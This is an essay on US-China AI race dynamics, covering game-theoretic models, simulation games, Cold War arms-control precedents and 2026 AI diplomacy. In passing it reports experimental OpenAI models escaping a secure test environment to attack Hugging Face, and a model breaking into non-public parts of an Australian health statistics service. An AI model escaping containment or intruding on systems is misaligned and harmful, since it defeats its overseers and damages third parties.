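Leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they fear, and many of their governments' actions are only slightly better evidence. A few days before the Shenzhen speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop China from using American-designed chips in data centres in five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil. A government that cares only about winning would do this, but so would one that wants a long enough lead to slow down safely, as Aschenbrenner recommends. Observers could tell which motive was at work only later, by whether the government used some of its lead for safety.

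A better test is how a government responds to a real loss of control. In 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. A government that feared losing control more than losing the race might have stopped similar experiments until it understood what had happened. Instead, Trump was calling the danger a hoax within weeks of OpenAI's report, although his administration did propose a channel for reporting incidents to China. This suggests that he is not very afraid of losing control, but it isn't conclusive, because the attack did limited damage and he may fear a larger one.

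The clearest sign that a government feared losing control of AI more than losing the race would be if it stopped its own most advanced project because of doubts about control while its rival carried on. In RAND's model, no state would do this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state level with its rival would do it only if it thought uncontrolled ASI was about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. The Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, but it was also in a dispute with the company. A ban would be better evidence that a government feared losing control if it applied to every laboratory with a similar model.

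Smaller sacrifices could also be evidence that a government believes the danger is real. A government might set aside scarce chips for research on controlling AI, or give its rival a control method that also had commercial value. A government that thought the danger was a hoax would have no reason to do either.

Observers could also watch what a government does when it becomes more confident that its rival is holding back. If it slows down as well, it was probably racing out of fear of being left behind. If it keeps going or speeds up, it wants to win more than it fears losing control.

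## Do states act as single rational players?

Most of the models described so far share five assumptions, and some of their conclusions hold only if the assumptions do.

| Assumption | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|
| There are only two players | A state that is fairly sure of its rival can hold back |
| Each state has one will | A government that prefers restraint will show it, and its conduct reveals its aims |
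| Everyone knows the payoffs | Two states that want only safety, and know this of each other, can count on mutual restraint |
| Both sides see the same risk | A large shared danger makes both sides willing to hold back |
| Each side chooses once, at the same time | Both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma |

The models also assume that every state works out its best reply and acts on it.

Adding players makes restraint harder, because any one of them can exploit a state that holds back. In the first section's trust dilemma, a state has to be two-thirds sure that nobody else will race before it holds back. If its rivals decide independently, it has to be about 82 per cent sure that each will hold back when there are two of them, and 90 per cent sure when there are four.

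### Misreading a rival

In the models, a government may be unsure of its rival's aims, but it draws the right conclusions from what it sees. But Jervis argued in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, see a rival's conduct as more centralised and planned than it is, and underestimate how threatening their own actions look. Each side can then mistake the other's fear for hostility, in what Jervis called a spiral.

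In an earlier example, learning that Beijing was racing raised Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing was greedy from 20 to only 33 per cent, because Beijing might have been racing out of fear. A president who cannot imagine anyone fearing the United States would instead become certain that Beijing was greedy. The same president might attribute any Chinese restraint to a shortage of chips, in which case no gesture would lower the estimate.

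Kydd's theory of reassurance does not allow for this kind of error, because in it a single well-chosen gesture is enough to show that a state is peaceful. *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (Jervis, 1988) cites the psychologist Charles Osgood's view that one or two cooperative acts are unlikely to break a spiral.

Jervis's larger objection in that article is that game theorists take preferences as given. They don't ask how often states are in a prisoner's dilemma, or how states form their preferences.

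American chip policy shows why a state's preferences need explaining. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, President Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China partly because they thought the first state to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. One of them, David Sacks, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which makes selling chips abroad a way to win. By November 2026 Washington was tightening its chip controls again. A game theorist could write a payoff table for each policy but couldn't use the tables to predict the change from one to the next.

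If Washington believes that selling chips is how it will dominate, Beijing can't infer restraint from its decision to ease chip controls. Easing them had looked like the most convincing reassurance the United States could offer, because a government bent on dominance would be very reluctant to do it.

### Who acts for the state?

Jervis cites two episodes from 1986. In August, the *New York Times* reported that a delay by the US Air Force was keeping the country within the limits of a 1979 arms agreement with the Soviet Union. In November, the United States exceeded those limits, and some critics thought one motive was to show that the scandal over arms sales to Iran had not paralysed the administration. A Soviet analyst who treated the United States as a single player could have misread the delay as restraint and the breach as a message to Moscow.

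In AI, the state is divided in another way, because companies train the leading models. A company may have less to lose from a catastrophe than its country does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to society.

Suppose, using RAND's numbers, that racing brings a gain of 16 and adds a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that counts the catastrophe as a loss of 200 faces a shared expected loss of 20, which puts it in a trust dilemma. A company that counts only its own ruin, at 100, faces an expected loss of 10 and does better to race whatever its competitors do.

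A government can order its companies to hold back, but it often depends on them for information. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The models don't specify where a state's estimate of its rival comes from, but some of Washington's came from a company with a financial interest in the answer.

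Other states face the same danger whether a government is unwilling or unable to restrain its companies. If Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington wants to hold back, and an 80 per cent chance that Washington could make its companies comply, its estimate of the chance of American restraint is 64 per cent, just below the two-thirds needed in the first section's example.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a similar doubt. Each of two firms would like to stop if the other does, but thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Each also learns of the other's decision only after a delay. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they always race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

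In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, seeing a rival's decision sooner can backfire at moderate levels of trust. It can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

### Does talk of a race create one?

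Some critics think the models do harm because politicians and executives repeat their central image of a race. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from a 2026 collection published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that talk of a race encourages each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile moves, to put speed first, and to see cooperation as a concession. Xiao worries most about accidents, because a government that already expects an attack may mistake an AI malfunction for one.

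The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes who has promoted the idea. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War". In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests on powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

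China's AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's latest five-year plan says only that it will explore ways of developing general AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. RAND's model also has one victor, since exactly one state builds AGI.

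The reply is that the two countries would compete whatever anyone called it, because a change of vocabulary would not reduce what a state gains by being first. They want the same markets, they fear each other's weapons, and the leaders of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Xiao accepts that competition will continue and asks only that governments manage the risks separately.

Whether talk of a race matters depends on the game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference, because each side races anyway. In a trust dilemma, talk that lowers a government's confidence that its rival will hold back from 70 to 60 per cent can be enough to start a race. Such talk can also weaken the people in each country who favour restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American AI plan, about a race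 for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

The American missile build-up after Khrushchev's boasts suggests that false beliefs about a rival can speed up a real race. For AI, the evidence so far is that companies profit from talk of a race and that officials repeat it. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could show that Chinese spending or policy had changed in response to what Americans said.

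### Forty-three games

Another way to study divided states is to have people play the parts. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

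In each turn, which represents about two years, every team chooses two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others will do. Teams can keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game continues until someone builds AI as transformative as the steam engine or farming.

The companies usually raced, and they neglected safety while telling governments how much it mattered. American companies often acted without their government's knowledge. In nearly every game, someone stole AI models or research secrets. In quite a few, the side behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Often more than one team finished on the last turn, and a single unsafe system was then enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.

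Cooperation usually came from governments that took control of their companies or partnered with them. It worked best when players recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns. Negotiations in the last minutes of a game usually failed.

When the teams did agree to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one major developer cheated. Agreements also tended to collapse when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

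Some teams paused well before AGI, and their games often went better. But no team delayed releasing its final system because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This is consistent with the concern that competitors abandon restraint near the end of a race.

The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often required a promise that the losing side would keep its independence and form of government. In RAND's terms, such a promise raises B, the value of coming second, which reduces the gain from racing. The players found it hard to make the promise binding, because a state with overwhelming power could break it.

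Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Three of them designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and only 17 of the 43 games have written records. They don't give exact counts for most of the patterns. The players were mostly young, well-off and from Europe or North America, so the finding that "China" behaved more consistently than the United States shows how such people imagine China.

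The game's design produced some of the results. The designers built it so that companies outran governments unless the governments acted early, and facilitators made nationalisation harder for the American team. The players' behaviour at the end is better evidence, since many of them knew a good deal about AI risk and raced anyway. But they may have been more reckless than real leaders, because they suffered no harm if the game's world ended. MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects while continuing to race, have the same weakness.

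### Copying what works

Developers might copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of calculating their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model on this idea in *To regulate or not*. They argued that theory was needed because there was so little data on AI races.

Their 100 virtual developers race in pairs for supremacy in a field of AI. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost of 1, or skip the precautions and move 1.5 times as fast. The pair also share a market worth 4 per round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A developer that always works unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

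Some developers always work safely, some never do, and others, called reciprocators, start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Occasionally a developer compares its results with another's, and the better a strategy has done, the more likely others are to adopt it.

If supremacy is near, only the prize matters much. If the prize is worth 1 when averaged over the time a safe developer needs to finish, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and finishes in two-thirds of the time, so if the chance of disaster is d, it gets 1.5(1 − d) and its rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.75(1 − d) each. These are the payoffs R, T, S and P of the earlier sections, so we can compare what imitation produces with the game a rational player would face.

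| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | Game for a rational player | What spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock: both do better by being unsafe | Unsafe work |
| 33 to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe work |
| 67 to 78% | Trust dilemma, threshold above one half | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Trust dilemma, threshold below one half | Safe work |

Developers who only copy success end up making the same choices as cautious, rational ones. In a trust dilemma, they settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the choice that does better on average if a rival is equally likely to pick either option. Reciprocity doesn't help when AI supremacy is near, because a developer that reciprocates falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

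If supremacy is very far off, the market matters more than the prize for reaching supremacy, and reciprocators do much better. They stop taking safety precautions as soon as they meet an unsafe rival, so it can exploit them for only one round. With no regulator watching, the model's payoffs imply that reciprocators displace unsafe developers once the chance of disaster passes 25 per cent, while developers that are always safe do so only above 64 per cent. If regulators catch unsafe work often enough, always being safe becomes the better strategy, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught.

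The 25 per cent figure is too favourable because the printed payoffs include the risk of disaster for developers that are always unsafe, but not for reciprocators that have switched to unsafe work. If both run the same risk, the figure is 50 per cent.

This result is weaker support for cooperation without verification than it may seem. Weak monitoring in the model means that a regulator seldom catches unsafe products, but the reciprocators always see what their rival did in the last round. Two suspicious governments may not be able to see each other's actions this way.

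Mistakes make matters worse between reciprocators, which copy each other's last move. If one misreads a safe round as unsafe, it retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and they alternate being unsafe until another mistake changes the pattern. Even if each misreads the other only 1 per cent of the time, each will be unsafe in about half of all rounds in a long enough race.

More competitors also make safety harder to sustain. Han and colleagues find that when supremacy is near and the group is large enough, safe work no longer prevails as developers copy one another, whatever the level of risk, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

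### The same race with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar race online. They played in pairs, each acting as a company. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner got a prize of 100, while tied players got half each. Winners could also lose everything, with a probability proportional to how often they had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

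The table gives the expected payoffs for players who do the same kind of work in every round.

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | none high enough |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% |

On these figures, a rational player should be much more willing to work safely when the maximum risk is 90 per cent than when it is 60 per cent. The experimenters had registered this comparison in advance and found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

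That doesn't prove the players were irrational, because they could mix the two kinds of work. Against a rival who is always safe, playing one unsafe round in nine wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, even at the highest setting. This strategy is worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

The rival's last move seemed to matter more. For a player who was level with the rival and had just worked safely, the odds of turning unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns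 only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect.

An imitation model fitted the experiment's results best when its players gave very little weight to payoffs. But the participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a danger they share with their rivals.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the race as a game. Some models could reproduce the rules but failed to track the score, and relabelling the options could change their choices. With three to five players, more competition had no consistent effect. These are good reasons not to use language models as stand-ins for governments in such exercises.

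### What is left of the models

Pham and colleagues write that the idealised race's "value is control", meaning that researchers can change one thing at a time and see what follows. Defenders of such simple models don't claim that governments think the way the models assume. A model can show that a race will continue when the shared danger is smaller than the gain from racing, even if no official has calculated either.

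Some errors also help cooperation. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two governments with an estimate of 10 race because a chain of doubt reaches that estimate at its fifteenth step. If both stopped reasoning after five steps, they would race only with estimates below 1. In RAND's model, two governments that both mistook a shared cost of 10 for one of 50 could hold back and get payoffs of 60 instead of 50. If only one made that mistake, the other could exploit it.

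Two conclusions hold under most of these changes. Developers race if the gain from racing is larger than the danger to whoever races, whether they calculate or copy others. There is also usually a range of danger in which the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other. Both conclusions hold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, even though its firms can change speed at any moment instead of choosing once. They race if the danger is low. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

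Trust thresholds can't be estimated exactly, because nobody knows the payoffs well enough to distinguish a threshold of 68 per cent from one of 80. A government that misreads its rival will also misjudge the probability that the rival can be trusted. The difference between thresholds of 10 and 90 per cent still matters, since it separates a state that needs only weak evidence from one that needs near certainty.

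Treating a state as a single player causes the most trouble for the theory of costly signals. A gesture may come from one faction, serve a domestic purpose, or bind nobody after the next election. To reassure a rival, a government has to show that it is both willing and able to restrain its own companies.

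## What rivals have agreed without inspection

Rival governments have sometimes promised to hold back or give up a dangerous weapon without letting inspectors check. The Soviet Union took part in the four best-known cases from the Cold War and its end. It openly abandoned one promise, secretly broke another and largely kept the other two.

### The pause in nuclear testing

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no agreement, but each announced that it would stop on the understanding that the others would too. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested again for 34 months.

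Each country could detect some of the others' nuclear tests. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a small underground one can look like an earthquake. Soviet-bloc and Western scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect most explosions down to five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the posts, and American physicists soon calculated that a large cavern could muffle a much bigger explosion.

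A few secret tests might have improved a warhead, but they wouldn't have changed the balance between states that already had hydrogen bombs. A state could gain more by secretly preparing to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so preparations must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded with underground tests two weeks later but didn't test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

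The promise had weakened by then. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, had tested four bombs. No one had settled what counted as a test, either. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. The Soviet Union couldn't detect these experiments, which the United States didn't regard as tests.

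In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from outside their territory. Underground tests stayed legal because the Soviet Union and the Western powers couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States also kept its laboratories ready to resume testing, so that it would lose less ground if the Soviet Union suddenly resumed again, as it had in 1961.

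A pause in AI training would have the same weakness as a moratorium on nuclear tests. A state could fully comply while collecting chips, data and untested ideas, then start an enormous training run whenever it chose. An atmospheric nuclear test made it obvious that a moratorium had ended, but other states might not notice a training run.

### The secret Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or storing germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

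Outsiders could learn almost nothing useful from looking at a facility, because a vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory use much of the same equipment, and laboratory research into curing a disease looks like research into spreading it. Soviet leaders expanded their programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

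In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

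The Soviet Union gained germ weapons, which the United States had given up, but it could hardly have used them on a large scale without risking nuclear retaliation. For the same reason, the United States lost little by keeping its word. President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer states to acquire a cheap substitute, so it preferred restraint whatever the Soviet Union did.

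American restraint was real but reassured hardly anyone in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme too, until he visited American sites at the end of 1991. If an AI laboratory quietly shelved a dangerous model, a foreign government would have even less reason to believe it had done so.

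### Gorbachev's cuts and the exchange of 1991

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. It would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and its own European territory. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

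Western governments could watch much of the Soviet cuts happen. Satellites can see tanks leaving their bases, and a division that has gone home needs time to come back, so breaking the promise would have gained the Soviet Union little. It also kept enough forces to defend itself even if the West made no cuts in return. It carried out most of the cuts, and in 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, with inspections. Shortly before the treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

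An earlier gesture had achieved much less. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for 18 months, and he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States carried on testing, and he resumed in February 1987. Kydd's theory of costly signals explains part of the difference. An aggressive state can resume testing whenever it likes, but it loses much of its ability to invade if it disbands the tank divisions that would lead the attack. But Washington wanted to test for its own reasons, so its refusal to stop doesn't prove that it misread the gesture.

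On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later with a similar list, and Yeltsin added to it in January 1992. Bush did not wait for a treaty because the previous nuclear treaty had taken nine years to negotiate, and he feared that the Soviet Union would break up first, leaving thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across new states.

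Outsiders could see some of the withdrawals but not whether the warheads were later taken apart. Neither side would have gained much by cheating, since both kept thousands of long-range weapons. By May 1992 the short-range weapons in the other Soviet republics had gone back to Russia, which removed the danger that worried Bush most. Russia never gave a full account of what it destroyed, and American officials later accused it of keeping some of the warheads it had promised to eliminate.

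### Why some promises held

The last row of the table shows how a pause in building ASI would compare.

| | Could a rival see a breach? | What a breach would gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test pause, 1958** | Large tests, but not preparations | Better warheads and a head start | Held for 34 months, then ended openly |
| **Germ weapons ban, 1972** | Hardly | A weapon the rival had given up | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
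| **Gorbachev's cuts, 1988** | Mostly | Little | Largely kept |
| **Exchange of 1991** | Withdrawals, but not destruction | Little | Largely kept, with some warheads in dispute |
| **Pause in building ASI** | Hardly | Possibly a decisive advantage | |

The promises that held were those where a breach would have been visible or hardly worthwhile, and usually both. This fits the first section's example, where the trust threshold is two-thirds. If a state can see a breach early and recover from most of the damage, S might be 1.5 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold to one-third.

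An agreement can fail even if violations are easy to see or the weapon has little military use. Everyone could see large nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union resumed them when it decided it needed them. Germ weapons were of little use against a nuclear power, and Soviet leaders built them anyway. States' motives for making a promise also matter. In 1988 the Soviet economy could no longer support such a large army, and in 1991 both the American and Soviet governments wanted the short-range nuclear weapons somewhere safe. They were giving up things they had partly stopped wanting, which is much easier than giving up a technology that might decide who dominates the world.

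In an older case, five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships without inspections. Battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide. The limits largely held until Japan, which wanted a bigger fleet, announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when historians know them well because something memorable happened. The Soviet Union was involved in four of them, and two date from the few years when its leaders were trying to end the Cold War. The cases also leave out promises that rivals considered but never made, and Coe and Vaynman think that most possible arms control never reaches agreement. An agreement that was secretly broken would count as a success if nobody had discovered the breach. For example, if Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived, the germ weapons ban might now look like proof that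 inspection is unnecessary.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised on AI

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't check whether either country does this, because the procedures and software involved are secret. But neither leader had much reason to hand that decision to a machine, whatever the other did. The statement doesn't rule out using AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and a false alarm from one of these could still mislead the person deciding.

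The two governments had also begun talks on AI itself. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. No second round followed before Biden left office. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks as one pillar of a stable relationship, rather like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

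Trump and Xi made a new start in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When reporters asked Trump what guardrails he had discussed, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. Semafor reported that he wanted the talks to develop ways of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors.

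The governments set up a more formal arrangement around the Washington summit in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which both include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by" November. The Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in" November. ABC News reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

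Both governments soon made clear that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

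Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. Nine days later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

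This pledge would be harder to keep than the nuclear one. An army whose drones can choose targets without waiting for an operator may react faster, so a state could gain by cheating. Outsiders watching a drone attack often can't tell who or what chose the targets. A government could also dispute what counts as a "major" action, just as Washington and Moscow could have argued over what counted as a nuclear test.

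### Whether the November round took place

Neither government seems to have announced a separate round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that they had not published a date for one. Bessent had said a week earlier that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or the round may have been delayed.

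It isn't clear which meeting was the first. China's commerce ministry said China and the US had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yet on 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

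The incident channel is just as vague. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. In September, Berkowitz (2026) had noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The two sides may have settled some of this in private, but the public record doesn't show that the channel is working yet.

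In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made the risk of war their threshold for alerting each other. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon and create such a risk. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create one.

An AI version would need to cover less obvious cases. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would want to hear from Washington before its own investigators found the intrusion. The arrangements published so far don't make clear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing.

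The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November also promises shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China, the two leading rivals, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that signed could keep every promise in it without slowing down, so it does little to reassure a rival about racing.

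### Why a warning takes so little trust

A government can benefit from warning its rival even if the rival never does the same. Suppose an experimental American model escapes and breaks into a Chinese bank. Assume that if Washington stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing mistakes this for a deliberate attack and retaliates, doing 30 units of harm to the United States. A warning that prevents the mistake avoids 3 units of expected harm. If the embarrassment and the secrets revealed by the warning do 1 unit of harm, Washington gains 2 units by warning, whatever Beijing does in similar cases. The threshold formula gives a negative result when cooperating alone is better than both sides refusing, so no trust is necessary.

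If Washington thinks Beijing will never trace the break-in, it loses nothing by staying silent and loses 1 by giving a warning. A channel therefore works better when both sides are good at tracing attacks, because each expects the other to find out anyway.

A government needs more trust to believe a warning than to send one, because a rival that had attacked on purpose might also call the attack an accident. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The sender could make its account more believable by supplying the model's records and helping to shut the model down.

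A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Beijing may see silence as a way to show displeasure or gain time. A permanent technical staff on each side might keep talking when ministers won't, which is one reason the missing details about staffing matter.

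### What sharing would give away

Other kinds of cooperation reveal more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* judges areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Applying the same concerns beyond research suggests a rough ranking of kinds of cooperation, from least revealing to most.

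| Area | What a rival could learn or gain |
|---|---|
| Shared protocols, such as when to report an incident | Very little, if they contain no details of models |
| Warnings about incidents | That something went wrong, and perhaps how |
| Research on verification | How checks work, and so how to evade them |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Which abilities a government fears, and how to bring them out in a model |
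| Methods for controlling AI | Ways to make a model more obedient, and so more useful |
| Access to models and data centres | Most of what a spy would want |

An area's position in the table can change with the details of the work. Teams from two countries can develop a method for checking chips on hardware that neither country uses for anything important. Using the method in a real data centre would reveal more, so that work belongs lower in the table. Similarly, testing whether a model follows instructions reveals much less than testing whether it can help design a virus.

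Bessent's plans for the dialogue fall mostly in the upper and middle rows. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command. China's public summary didn't list these subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a similar exchange on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They want to exclude export controls and access to American models, and to avoid anything like an arms control negotiation. Because the Geneva talks stalled, they also want each delegation to include technical experts alongside senior officials.

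Their plan avoids nearly everything that requires trust. It also avoids nearly everything that would slow either country down.

### Whether small steps lead to restraint

Supporters of such talks can point to nuclear testing. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking their size. In 1990 the two countries brought into force a pair of treaties on underground explosions that they had signed in the 1970s. The shared research had helped settle how to verify a limit before the governments were willing to accept it. AI researchers could work together in the same way on checks for training runs, so that a method is ready if leaders ever want one.

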